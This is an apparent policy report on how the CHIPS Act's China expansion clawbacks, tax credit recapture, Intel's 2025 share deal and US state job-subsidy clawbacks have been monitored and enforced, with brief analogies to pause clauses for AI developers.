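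A mitigation agreement with the Commerce Department does not by itself protect the tax credit, so a company could keep its grant and still face a tax bill for the same cleanroom. The two sides might be able to avoid this. Because a mitigation agreement amends the required agreement, they could presumably use it to exclude the cleanroom from that agreement's definition of a significant transaction, and the tax definition would then change with it. The regulations do not address that possibility, and a careful company would want the IRS to confirm it in writing.

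Companies often have more money at stake in the credit than in the award. Samsung expected to invest $37 billion in Texas. If only half of that qualified for the 35 percent credit, Samsung would receive about $6.5 billion, compared with its award of $4.7 billion. The difference is greater for TSMC and the American memory-chip maker Micron, whose awards are now less than 4 percent of their planned investment, although the parts of those plans that start after 2026 will not qualify. Unlike the grant programme, the credit has no fixed budget, and it extends the ban on expansion to companies that never applied for a grant.

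A company with too little tax to offset can elect to receive the credit as a payment, under a separate rule in the Federal Register (2024). It must first register with the IRS, so the agency can at least identify these companies. They face recapture on the same terms as companies that use the credit to reduce their tax.

The tax ban is much harder to monitor than the grant ban. A company with a grant must describe its Chinese expansion to the government in advance, but a company with only the credit doesn't have to. The Treasury considered requiring extra records, and one commenter proposed a short form, filed with each year's tax return, asking whether the company had made a forbidden expansion. The Treasury decided that ordinary business records were enough. The IRS has to rely on the company to add the extra tax to its return, or on an auditor to discover that it should have. Tax returns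 are confidential, so outsiders would probably learn of a recapture only if the company disclosed it or went to court.

A company that hides a breach can owe interest under the tax rules that it would not owe under the grant rules. The extra tax is owed for the year of the expansion, and interest ordinarily runs from the date the tax was due, even if the IRS finds out later. But the IRS generally has only three years after a company files a return to assess more tax, with longer limits for cases such as fraud, whereas the grant rule sets no limit of its own on how far back a review can reach. If a company expanded in 2027 and said nothing, it could be too late for the IRS to assess the tax by 2032, with several years of the company's ban still to run.

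## How closely the CHIPS conditions have been monitored and enforced

The Commerce Department tracks in detail what CHIPS recipients build in the United States, because it pays them to build it. Much less is public about how it monitors what they do in China. The fullest evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and has reviewed the factory awards twice. Neither review examined whether recipients had obeyed the Expansion Clawback or the Technology Clawback.

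### Payments for finished work

The first review, GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), covered awards from September 2024 to July 2025 and examined how the department had chosen projects and set amounts. The second, GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), extended the list of awards to 15 July 2026, but its figures on payments, milestones and amendments stop in April, so the totals depend on the cutoff date.

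| Date | Projects | Direct funding awarded | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 40 | $30.9 billion | $6 billion |
| April 2026 | 42 | $31.2 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 15 July 2026 | 49 | $31.7 billion | No figure |

GAO's summary of the second review gives the total as $31.5 billion, while the main text gives $31.2 billion. The $13.1 billion paid is about 42 percent of either total.

Intel received $7.865 billion of the $13.1 billion paid out, or 60 percent, largely under amended terms that released it from its remaining milestones. The department had paid the other recipients about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, so it could still withhold roughly $18 billion from them. That amount will shrink as the factories are built. The last milestone is due in 2033, and some projects will finish far sooner. The department certified TSMC's first subsidised Arizona factory, which had a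 $2.9 billion award, as complete in June 2025, more than nine years before the company's ban on expansion in China ends. TSMC still had money to come for two other factories, but the department would have had nothing left to withhold from a company with a single project.

By April 2026, 11 recipients had collected payment for 24 milestones, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. They finished about half of these on or before the anticipated date. GAO also found that they met the contractual due date for all 20 milestones that had one. Another 125 milestones were in progress, nine of them past their anticipated date and none past its due date. These counts exclude Intel's six projects and the seven that the department funded after April.

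The number 24 also appears in GAO's earlier review, where it refers to milestones. By July 2025, companies had reported completing 24 of 161 milestones, and the department was still checking many of the reports. It had verified 18 of 35 payment requests, a total that included 11 for workforce training.

The department seems to check these claims with some care. Of the 24 milestone payments, 18 matched the amount in the agreement, five were lower by an average of $15.4 million, and one was $9 million higher. GAO accepted that there were valid reasons for such differences, such as a company's costs turning out lower than forecast. The payments averaged more than $200 million each, which gives companies a strong reason to prove they met their milestones, but no such payment depends on a company showing that it has not expanded in China.

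### The three milestone dates

The agreements use three kinds of date, with different consequences.

- The anticipated date is when the company expects to finish a milestone. If it finishes late, it still gets paid.
- The due date, or "longstop" date, is the last day on which the company can finish a milestone and still collect the payment for it.
- The clawback date applies to the project as a whole. If the company has not completed the project by then, the department may demand back money it has already paid.

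A company can therefore run late for some time without penalty, then lose one payment, and face repayment only at the end. Even then the department "may" recover the money, whereas the CHIPS Act requires it to do so after a breach of the China bans unless a mitigation agreement is available.

The parties can also change milestone dates, and two recipients had done so by April 2026. One added a milestone and moved some anticipated dates, but did not change its due dates or clawback date. The other changed at least one date for every milestone in two projects, and its changes included anticipated, due and clawback dates. Both projects are now expected to finish two years later than agreed. The company told GAO that it had delayed them to make room for a new project elsewhere that it could bring into operation sooner.

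GAO does not name this company, but it may be Micron. Micron added projects to its award in 2025 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, later delayed the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030.

The change may well have been sensible, since the government wants working factories and the company had found a quicker way to get one. But it also shows that a clawback date is less firm than it appears, because a company that expects to miss it can ask for a new one, and a department that wants the factory has good reason to agree. Only one recipient had moved its due dates, so such changes explain little of the good record on milestones so far.

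The department amended agreements with 14 recipients between January 2025 and April 2026. It changed the workforce commitments of nine of them, including by dropping requirements to provide childcare. The department also gave up "upside sharing" on two projects and revised it on a third. Under upside sharing, a company pays the government part of any profit above a high threshold, which discourages it from understating its expected profits to win a larger award. The department had negotiated such terms for 27 of the first 40 projects.

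Most of these changes favoured the companies, although the government gained shares in Intel and a right to buy shares in another recipient. The changes were negotiated, and GAO reports none of them as a penalty for breaking a condition.

### No recorded action over China

By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had identified no factory award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. It relied on NIST's public list of awards, which might not show a suspended payment or a private settlement. The CRS report and GAO's two reports describe no reviews under either China ban, no mitigation agreements and no repayments for a breach. They cover events only up to mid-2026 at the latest, so there may have been a case since then.

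The absence of recorded cases could mean that no company broke a ban, that the department missed a breach, or that it found one and dealt with it privately. Most likely, no recipient has greatly expanded a factory in China. The department announced the first award only in September 2024 and most of the others between that November and January 2025. Few recipients have chip factories in China, and those that do face other obstacles to enlarging them.

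### Factories that export controls already restrict

The ban on expansion affects only a minority of recipients, but they account for most of the direct funding. Four recipients with plants in China had $18.2 billion of the $30.9 billion that GAO counted in July 2025. Samsung makes NAND flash memory in Xi'an, SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing and Shanghai, and Micron packages and tests memory in Xi'an.

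Export controls already restricted CHIPS recipients' most valuable options for expanding in China. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to send American chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For memory chips, the controls begin where the legacy category in the CHIPS rules ends.

Samsung and SK hynix at first had standing permission to bring such equipment into their existing Chinese factories. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would end this permission. It said it intended to license equipment to keep the factories running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

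If Samsung leaves the capacity of its Xi'an factory unchanged until 2034, it will have complied with the Expansion Clawback. But this will be weak evidence that the threat of losing $4.7 billion held it back, because it would have struggled to equip a larger factory anyway. The export policy is in one respect stricter than the subsidy condition, which permits small expansions and more advanced machines.

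The clawback adds more to existing restrictions on older chips and packaging, where export controls are looser. Even there, companies may lose little by obeying it, because the rules leave legacy factories more room to grow. Some companies may not want to expand. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that TSMC planned to cut its production of older chips and that other large chipmakers had signalled similar plans.

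There would be good evidence that the clawback changes behaviour if a recipient had the equipment, customers and legal permission to expand in China but gave up the expansion to keep its award. GAO and the Congressional Research Service describe no such case. A pause clause would be hard to test for the same reason. If an AI developer obeyed it for three years while no trigger occurred, outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether it would stop when stopping was expensive.

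### Whether the department would notice a breach

The office that runs the programme lost more than half its employees in 2025 because of government-wide staff cuts, according to the inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025). Staffing at NIST as a whole fell 18 percent, from 3,894 employees in 2024 to 3,203 in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

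In May 2024, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the CHIPS programme had no comprehensive plan for its workforce. The department then announced 18 awards worth up to $30.5 billion in nine weeks, and the inspector general warned that this pace could lead to rushed decisions and gaps in compliance. The department mainly used a type of agreement that is exempt from many federal procurement rules, which made the awards quicker to issue but, in the inspector general's view, harder to oversee.

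The loss of staff probably matters little for breaches that companies report themselves. The department estimates that officials would need at most 800 hours to review a year's notifications, less than half a year's work for one person. Finding unreported breaches takes far more work, because someone has to compare a company's statements with its equipment purchases, visit factories or follow up tips. An office that has lost half its staff is likely to handle payment requests first.

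Commerce officials told GAO that they worked with Justice Department programmes to monitor recipients and projects for national security threats. Some award agreements also encourage companies to build relationships with the FBI. These contacts could help uncover a forbidden research partnership. GAO gives no details of what the monitoring involves or what it has found.

Audits have not filled the gap so far. The CHIPS Act requires the inspector general to examine, among other things, whether companies received enough guidance about violations and whether the department took appropriate enforcement action. A first audit under these requirements, begun in February 2025, examined recipients' eligibility. Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists only one audit of the factory programme, which covers payments. The inspector general announced the start of that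 audit on 3 August 2026 in the memorandum *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements* (2026). By then, the department had paid out more than $13 billion.

The payments audit will examine whether NIST oversees payments effectively and whether recipients spent the money as the law and the programme require. It may reveal misuse of funds in Arizona or Texas. But a company can spend its whole award correctly and still break the ban on expansion with its own money, so the audit could miss the breach. An AI developer could likewise spend a public grant as agreed and still carry on a forbidden training run on computers it rents privately.

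The department has also resisted advice on audits. GAO's *Selected Programs Did Not Fully Include Identified Practices to Enhance Oversight* (2025) compared the written procedures of five federal programmes with nine requirements and recommended practices for preventing fraud and waste. The CHIPS fund met all but one, as it had no documented procedure for evaluating audits, including recovery audits, which look for payments the government should get back. GAO made recommendations to four agencies, and only Commerce did not agree to them. The fund's results are reassuring about fraud, although GAO based some of them on documents from before the awards, and none of the nine practices concerns the department's ability to detect a breach of the China bans.

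### Whether the public would hear of one

GAO's account of the amendments shows that the terms of many CHIPS awards can change without outsiders being able to follow the changes. The Congressional Research Service, working mostly from public records, named Micron, TSMC and Intel as recipients whose awards or spending plans had changed. GAO, which had access to the agreements, counted 14 recipients with amended terms. It did not name the second company that had given the government a right to buy its shares, because the details were proprietary.

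The department could treat a mitigation agreement the same way, since it is also a negotiated amendment. But GAO analysed the amendments made up to the end of April 2026, so it would probably have come across any such agreement. GAO mentions none, which is fairly good evidence that none existed by then. Its silence is weaker evidence about reviews that ended without an amendment, such as one in which a company dropped its plans after a warning.

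Congress has shown more interest in money and construction. In a September 2025 report, the House Appropriations Committee drew attention to NIST's duty to update Congress on the programme's funds, particularly on upside sharing and project milestones. Publishing regular counts of notifications, reviews and mitigation agreements, without company names, would reveal few trade secrets and would let outsiders tell whether there were no breaches or nobody was checking for them.

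### The Natcast award

The department has recovered money from one large CHIPS recipient, Natcast, but for a reason unrelated to any breach. Natcast was a nonprofit set up to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research consortium that Congress had ordered the department to establish. It received awards worth $7.4 billion from the Act's separate research budget, under agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. By early 2025 it had 200 member companies and universities and had promised $825 million to a research facility in New York.

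In August 2025, the Commerce Department wrote to Natcast that the corporation's creation had broken federal law, that their agreement was therefore void, and that the department would no longer abide by it. The law prohibits an agency from establishing a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. NIST had recruited the committee that chose Natcast's board, and lawyers in a Justice Department office concluded that the government had in effect established the corporation. The same office had earlier advised that Natcast's creation was lawful, but said it had since found errors in its reasoning.

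Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September 2025. The Commerce Department reclaimed most of the money it had paid Natcast, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. GAO also counted at least two years of planning as lost.

The recovery was fast compared with the 164 days or more that a review of a suspected expansion can take. But Natcast was an unusually easy target, because it was a nonprofit that depended on the government for its existence and much of its money was evidently still recoverable. Samsung or Micron would have spent the award on a factory and could afford to fight for years in court. The legal argument used against Natcast would not work against them either, since the government did not create them.

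Other recipients also risk losing support without having broken any condition. In all, the department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion research budget. In December 2025, it ended a $285 million award for a research institute because the work no longer matched the administration's priorities. Another recipient, with a $100 million award for research on chip packaging, completed milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, was not paid for them, and then stopped work. GAO does not report that either recipient had violated its agreement.

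This record makes the government's power over its recipients look considerable, but it also makes a clawback less effective at holding a company to a promise. A company has less reason to comply if it may lose the support anyway after an election or a new legal opinion. Suppose an AI developer expects $900 million of public compute over the next few years but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the government will cancel it whatever the developer does. Complying with a pause then preserves only $600 million on average, which the developer will weigh against the profits from continuing to train.

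## What Intel's 2025 share deal removed from its award and what it kept

In August 2025, the Commerce Department paid Intel the rest of its CHIPS award and released the company from most of the award's conditions in exchange for shares. The Expansion Clawback and the Technology Clawback stayed in force. Intel has filed both the original agreement and the amendment, so outsiders can see which conditions the department gave up in exchange for the shares.

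### The award and the pressure to change it

The original agreement, dated 25 November 2024, offered Intel up to $7.865 billion for six projects. In Arizona, Intel was to build two factories and modernise a third ($3.94 billion). It was also to build a factory in Ohio ($1.5 billion) and modernise plants in Oregon ($1.86 billion) and New Mexico ($500 million). The remaining $65 million was for training and other workforce programmes.

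Intel would collect the money as it met milestones, and the Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico projects were subject to profit sharing. The agreement also limited Intel's ability to sell its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Tech Monitor reported that Intel had to keep at least 50.1 percent of the foundry if it became a separate private company.

In December 2024, Intel's chief financial officer called the award "an ironclad agreement", according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is asking a Delaware court to cancel the share deal. His account is one-sided, but he takes his payment figures from Intel's quarterly report. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and had requested another $850 million that it had earned but not yet received.

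It is unclear whether the department held that money back on purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signalled in March that he could withhold promised grants, and Intel had warned investors that it did not know when the government would pay.

The pressure then turned to Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. On 5 August, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Tan's Chinese investments. Two days later, President Trump called Tan "highly CONFLICTED" and demanded that he resign immediately. Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the Oval Office on 11 August, according to CTech. Trump later said he had asked Tan for a 10 percent stake and that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job", as Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) reported. Intel's board approved the deal on 22 August.

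Tan may have been more willing than this suggests. Lutnick said Tan had told him at an earlier meeting that he did not want the grants as handouts. Still, Tan was negotiating with a president who had just told him to resign and a department that owed his company $850 million, so he would have found it hard to refuse.

### What the amendment changed

The parties carried out the deal on 27 August by amending the award agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the full text.

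| Condition | Main basis | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion Clawback and Technology Clawback | CHIPS Act | Kept |
| Award money only for eligible costs, and not for foreign factories, dividends or share buybacks | CHIPS Act | Kept |
| Commitments to workers and communities | CHIPS Act | Kept, but only until the projects are "complete" |
| Repayment if a project misses its completion date | CHIPS Act and contract | Kept, with "complete" redefined |
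| Construction and production milestones | Contract | Deleted |
| Profit sharing | Contract | Deleted |
| General five-year limit on share buybacks | Contract | Deleted |
| Regular reports to the department | Contract | Deleted |

Intel may also move money between projects, as long as no project receives more than $3 billion. It could therefore spend the whole Ohio award in other states.

The department paid Intel the remaining $5.695 billion on the same day, so it no longer holds back any money from the award. It still owes Intel payments from a separate $3.2 billion award under Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips.

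Some trade websites have reported that Intel received a milestone payment in 2026 for its Ohio factory. These reports conflict with the amendment, which removed the milestones, and with Intel's statement that it received the full remaining amount in August 2025.

### Why the completion clawback no longer works

The amendment kept the completion clawback and its original dates but changed what "complete" means. Every project now counts as complete once Intel has paid a total of $7.865 billion in eligible costs across all six.

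Intel certified that it had already spent that much. The department agreed and treated all six projects as complete at the time of the amendment, according to GAO. The Ohio factory was therefore complete under the contract, although Intel had said a month earlier that it was slowing construction there. The threshold was also low for Intel, which put its capital spending over the previous five years at $108 billion.

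Intel can't trigger the clawback by missing a deadline for something it has already done. The department would presumably have a claim if Intel's certificate proved false, but not if Intel never finished the Ohio factory.

The new definition also seems to have ended Intel's commitments to workers and communities and a restriction on dealings with certain foreign parties. Both conditions apply only during the "period of performance", which now ends when the projects are complete, so on a literal reading they lapsed as soon as the amendment took effect. But Intel's summary of the amendment still lists restrictions on giving such parties control among those that remain, so Intel and the government may not read the text this way.

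### Conditions in the Act and conditions in the contract

The deal mostly kept the conditions that Congress had written into the CHIPS Act and removed most of those that appeared only in Intel's contract. Share buybacks are the clearest example. The Act still forbids companies to spend award money on buybacks. Intel had also agreed to generally refrain from buybacks with any money for five years. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded that the amendment to Intel's contract had removed that promise.

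These terms probably survived because the department had no power to waive what Congress had required. In the share agreement, it released Intel from its obligations "to the maximum extent permissible", which suggests that its lawyers waived everything the Act allowed them to. The administration may also have wanted to keep the China bans for their own sake. But the ban on spending award money on dividends also survived, and it has nothing to do with China, so the legal explanation seems stronger.

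One exception to the pattern is a contractual term the department kept to protect itself, which requires Intel to cover up to $2 billion of the department's costs if outsiders bring claims over the projects. A more important exception is the completion clawback. The Act tells the Secretary of Commerce to set target dates for major projects and to recover money when companies miss them, but it lets the contract define completion. The department could therefore keep the required clause and remove its effect.

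The Expansion Clawback has a similar weakness, because the Act leaves the meaning of a "significant transaction" to each company's agreement. The department and Intel left the guardrail annex unchanged in August 2025, but a later amendment could set the threshold so high that the ban covered almost nothing, and a court would have to decide whether the Act allowed that. A pause obligation that existed only in a contract would be even easier to negotiate away.

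The amendment also removed the contract's reporting annex, and GAO found that the department no longer requires progress reports on the deleted milestones. Intel must still notify the Secretary before a significant transaction that may expand chipmaking in China, because that duty comes from the department's regulation. The department should still hear about a planned expansion if the company is honest, but it has lost regular reports that might have helped it detect a concealed one.

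### When the enforcer owns shares

The share deal made the US government Intel's largest shareholder. The Commerce Department holds the shares and also decides whether Intel has broken the China bans. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel put more than a third of them in escrow, to be released as the government makes its Secure Enclave payments.

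If Intel had to repay its full award, its value would fall by roughly $7.865 billion. With 9.9 percent of the shares, the government would bear about $0.78 billion of that loss. It would still be about $7.1 billion better off, so its shareholding alone should not deter it from enforcing the ban.

The market's reaction to a finding against Intel could matter much more. GAO valued the government's stake at about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, so if the share price fell by 18 percent, the government would lose slightly more on its shares than it recovered from the award. The price might well fall that far, because the finding could also raise doubts about Intel's relations with its most important political backer.

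Officials could protect the value of the government's shares without breaking any rule. They could decline to open a review of a research partnership, or negotiate a lenient mitigation agreement after an expansion. The Secretary already has discretion to do both, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the share price had influenced either decision.

Owning shares gives the department little help with enforcement in return. The government must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, so it would learn no more from its shares about an Intel expansion in China than any other investor would.

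### The case for taking shares

The administration regarded the original award as a giveaway. "We think America should get the benefit of the bargain," Lutnick said, as Fortune (2025) reported. The financial return has supported him so far. The stake is now worth five times the $8.9 billion that the government agreed to pay for it, using money it had already promised Intel. The original agreement capped the government's share of profits at 75 percent of what it had paid for the projects concerned, or about $4.5 billion.

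A government can also use equity to enforce a promise. The government received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million new Intel shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to deter the company from selling that much of the business.

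At the July 2026 share price of $102.99, the government could use the warrant to buy shares worth $24.8 billion for $4.8 billion. The new shares would lower the price somewhat, but the government would gain nearly $20 billion, largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That is more than twice the largest possible repayment of the award. A sale of the foundry would also be hard to hide, and the penalty for it rises with the share price, whereas the clawback is fixed in dollars and matters less to Intel as the company grows.

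Warren objected that the government had bought shares and given up what Intel had promised the public in return. The 2024 award was meant to support more than $100 billion of investment, and after the deal Intel no longer had to build the factories. She accepted public ownership in principle, and had co-sponsored an amendment that would have required warrants, equity or senior debt in exchange for CHIPS money. She also expected the shares to be a poor investment, and so far she has been wrong. Her main objection still stands, because a higher share price does not oblige Intel to finish a factory in Ohio.

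Paisner argues from the shareholders' side that Intel gave up a tenth of the company for money it had already earned or had a right to receive, and that no law lets the department take shares. The first claim is overstated, because most of the $5.695 billion still depended on future milestones. Intel received that money early and no longer had to meet the milestones.

His second claim is more serious. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later find the deal unauthorised or void. The amendment describes Intel's release from its conditions as part of what it received in exchange for the shares. If a court cancelled the shares, it might also have to decide whether the old milestones and reporting duties applied again.

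The department has since made equity a regular part of its awards. GAO lists six companies that agreed to provide it between August 2025 and July 2026:

| Company | Direct funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Using AI to develop chipmaking materials |
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million | Mining, metals and magnets |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon carbide chips for harsh conditions |
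| Crucible Metals | $210 million | A metal refinery |
| xLight | $150 million | A light source for chipmaking machines |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Magnets |

USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth as much as its grant, plus warrants worth about $302 million in connection with a $1.3 billion loan. The department also plans to take equity as part of nine quantum computing awards worth about $2 billion and seven computing supply chain awards worth $874 million. But GlobalFoundries, which received its CHIPS award under the previous administration, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it.

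GAO withheld further details of the stakes in the other five companies because the information is proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much the government would lose on its shares by enforcing a condition against any of them.

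## How US states have enforced job and investment clawbacks

US states and cities were using clawbacks decades before the CHIPS Act. Most of these clawbacks enforce performance conditions, in which a company promises to create a certain number of jobs, invest a certain amount, or both in return for a grant or tax break. Jobs are far easier to count than secret research partnerships or training runs, so clawbacks should work here if they work anywhere. But the record is mixed. Some states have recovered most of an award from a company that fell short, while many other companies have missed their targets without losing any money.

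Before clawback clauses were common, a government that felt cheated by a company had to sue. Greg LeRoy, founder of the campaign group Good Jobs First, lists several suits from the 1980s and early 1990s in *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* by Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues (2012). They include cases against Hasbro in Chicago and General Motors in Michigan and Ohio. States and cities then began writing repayment terms into their laws and contracts.

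### What a typical deal contains

The average large deal gives a company $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, according to *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020). That is about $119,000 per job. The data cover deals big enough to attract press coverage, so smaller subsidies probably cost less per job. Some large deals cost much more per job. In 2008, Volkswagen agreed to build a plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, spend almost $1 billion and hire 2,000 people in return for a subsidy worth over $500 million, or over $250,000 per job.

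If the company misses its target, the contract may let the government demand money back, pay a lower rate in future or cancel the rest of the deal. Clawbacks are often proportional, so if the recipient of an average deal created only 1,200 of its 1,500 jobs, it would repay a fifth of the subsidy, or $35.6 million. Proportional clawbacks are more lenient than the CHIPS rule, under which even a small breach normally costs the recipient the whole award. Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms* explains that a company that closes or leaves the state may owe the full amount with interest.

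Other programmes use pay-on-performance, the strictest kind of holdback, in which the company hires first and collects its grant or tax credit afterwards. Austin works this way, according to The American Prospect. It is also selective, and signed deals for only a handful of the more than 250 projects it was presented with between 2004 and 2012.

### How much enforcement Good Jobs First could find in 2012

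Mattera and colleagues examined 238 major programmes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, which together cost more than $11 billion a year. They read the laws and regulations, asked the agencies to confirm their reading, and scored each programme on its reporting, verification and penalties.

| Feature | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Companies must report their results | 215 |
| Companies must report, but no agency checks independently | 67 |
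| Some penalty for missing a target | 178 |
| A clawback among the penalties | 124 |
| Payment only after performance, with no separate penalty | 41 |
| Agency publishes overall enforcement figures | 21 |
| Agency names companies that fell short | 38 |
| Agency names companies it penalised | 14 |

Many penalties were also weaker than they looked. In 53 programmes, officials could choose whether to apply them, and in another 31 the rules excused companies for reasons such as an economic downturn or a "good faith effort".

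Good Jobs First originally wanted to measure how often states applied their penalties, but many agencies had no data or would not share it. Some officials seemed to exaggerate how tough they were and others to play it down to avoid putting off business. The group therefore treated online disclosure as a sign that an agency took enforcement seriously. This is a weak proxy, since an agency could collect every debt and publish nothing, and Good Jobs First itself campaigns for disclosure. The counts in the table do not depend on this proxy. They show that most states had the legal tools by 2012 and that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether states used them.

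Some states have since adopted stricter rules. Virginia added a clawback to its Small Business Investment Grant Fund in 2019, after an evaluation by the legislature's auditors (Pew Charitable Trusts, *How Tax Incentive Evaluations Have Changed Policy*, 2019). A 2021 Ohio law requires the state auditor to check expired awards every year. Maryland and Texas publish the names of companies that have repaid money, with the amounts.

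Disclosing subsidies to the public may do less to control their cost than reporting them to other state agencies. Texas McCombs' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching* describes a study by Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Aneesh Raghunandan of 48,243 mostly small subsidies in 27 states between 2008 and 2015. The cost per new job fell by up to $8,100 where the law made the granting agency report its subsidies to other state agencies. Laws that required public disclosure had little effect, partly because governments switched to kinds of subsidy the laws did not cover or posted outdated information. Nearly all the states had an internal reporting law at some point in the period, so the comparison must rest largely on when they had one. Still, it makes sense that an agency would take more care when another part of government can check its work.

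### How often companies fall short

About 63 percent of subsidies to publicly traded companies meet their job targets, according to Duke University's *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise* (2022), by Qingkai Dong, Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal. The sample consists of subsidies awarded between 2004 and 2015 (published version, Raghunandan 2023). The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers could study only subsidies whose results were available, and governments that disclose results may choose their recipients more carefully.

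Profitable, growing companies were more likely to meet their targets, while heavily indebted companies and those with more violations of federal labour law were less likely to. Companies that had donated to state campaigns and received their subsidy in a re-election year were 13.7 to 15.8 percentage points less likely to meet their targets. A governor who needs an announcement before an election may not be very demanding about whether the company delivers.

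The study measures how missing targets affected companies' reputations and later subsidies, not how often states imposed penalties. Companies that met their targets were more likely to win further subsidies, especially in the same state. This gives companies that expect to expand again a reason to meet their targets even if nobody enforces the clawback, but it has little effect on a company that needs only one subsidy. The study also found no link between meeting targets and the ratings that socially minded investors use.

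Of 60 companies with job commitments whose awards ended in 2024, 39 missed a target, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025). The auditors also asked what the state's Department of Development had done about companies that fell short in earlier years.

| Year award ended | Tax credits that fell short | No action | Loans that fell short | No action |
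|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 2022 | 33 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 2023 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Over the three years, the department took no action on 39 of 92 tax credits and 19 of 20 loans. These figures somewhat overstate its negligence. The auditors counted a company as noncompliant if it missed any target even slightly, so they included HumanIT Solutions, which had created 98 percent of its promised jobs and nearly four times its promised payroll. In several cases, the department had decided that a company was close enough to its targets. The four borrowers from 2021 were also up to date on their loans, so the state was getting its money back even though it had not got the jobs.

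The department's main defence is that its tax credits are performance-based. A company receives a percentage of the payroll it adds, so one that creates no jobs gets no credit, a spokesman said in Signal Ohio's *Most job creation tax credits failed to create Ohio jobs as promised*. This defence works for Truepill, an online pharmacy that promised 120 jobs and, by the auditors' count, created none. It is less convincing for companies that create half the jobs they promised and collect the credit on those, because the state set the rate for the larger project. The spokesman said he could not comment on that "hypothetical" situation, although the department often deals with it by cutting the rate. In the 2021 group, it cut several companies' rates. It also ended the credit for Inogen, a medical device maker, and recovered $1.5 million from the company.

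Enforcing a clawback depends on knowing how many jobs a company created, and the first count comes from the company. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Ohio Department of Development Economic Development Awards* (2025) reports that when auditors asked for evidence behind 14 of the latest tax credits, only eight companies' reports matched their documents. Two companies supplied no documents. One of them, Findlay Machine & Tool, had reported 458 percent of its promised jobs, the highest figure on the list, and the auditors' table still marks it as compliant. Its figures may be accurate, but nobody outside the company could confirm them. If an AI developer reported its own training runs under a pause clause, the funder would have the same problem, and it would have no payroll tax records to check the reports against.

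### Targets that change after the deal

A state can also avoid a clawback by lowering the target. In 2020, Ohio's attorney general complained that the state's development agency had reduced or removed requirements in some grants, so that the recipients complied after the fact (Associated Press, 2020). That helps to explain why the *2020 Economic Development Accountability Report* (Ohio Attorney General's Office, 2020) put compliance at 95 percent for grants but only 51 percent for tax credits. In 2016, auditors found that New York had adjusted job targets in its Excelsior programme to match the number of jobs companies had created, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

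The best evidence on renegotiation comes from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which pays companies to choose Texas over another state. Between its creation in 2003 and November 2024, it made 208 awards worth $829 million for 117,412 promised jobs, according to the Texas Office of the Governor's *Texas Enterprise Fund 2025 Legislative Report* (2025). Companies file annual reports, and state officials visit their sites.

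Texas has recovered roughly 17 percent of the money it paid out on Texas Enterprise Fund awards from fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The subtotals in the Texas Office of the Governor's *Texas Enterprise Fund (TEF)* (2026) add up to $462 million paid out, about $30 million clawed back and $49 million in other repayments. More than a third of the recovered money came from one aircraft-parts maker, Triumph Aerostructures (formerly Vought), which had promised 3,000 jobs and returned $29.7 million of its $35 million award. The file-storage company Dropbox created 67 of 170 promised jobs and had to return about $430,000 of $500,000, according to the newspaper article *Promotion of Texas Enterprise Fund focuses on ‘clawback’ provisions*. Texas can therefore be stricter than a proportional rule would require, since Dropbox missed its target by 61 percent and lost 86 percent of its award.

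But the published ledger leaves out the amendments. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that when the researchers Jensen and Thrall requested the fund's contracts, they learned that 46 of 165 companies had renegotiated them without any public announcement. Some companies got a lower target or a later deadline. Others got a broader definition of a job, which let them count staff at subsidiaries outside the original project. One amendment cut a company's job requirement the day before its deadline.

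In 2008, Texas lowered the job target in Lockheed Martin's contract from 800 to 550 and cut the company's grant nearly in proportion, from $5.48 million to $4 million. The ledger lists only the new figures, which can mislead outsiders. Lockheed eventually reported 305 jobs, which is 55 percent of the target in the ledger but 38 percent of the original one. It later repaid about $770,000.

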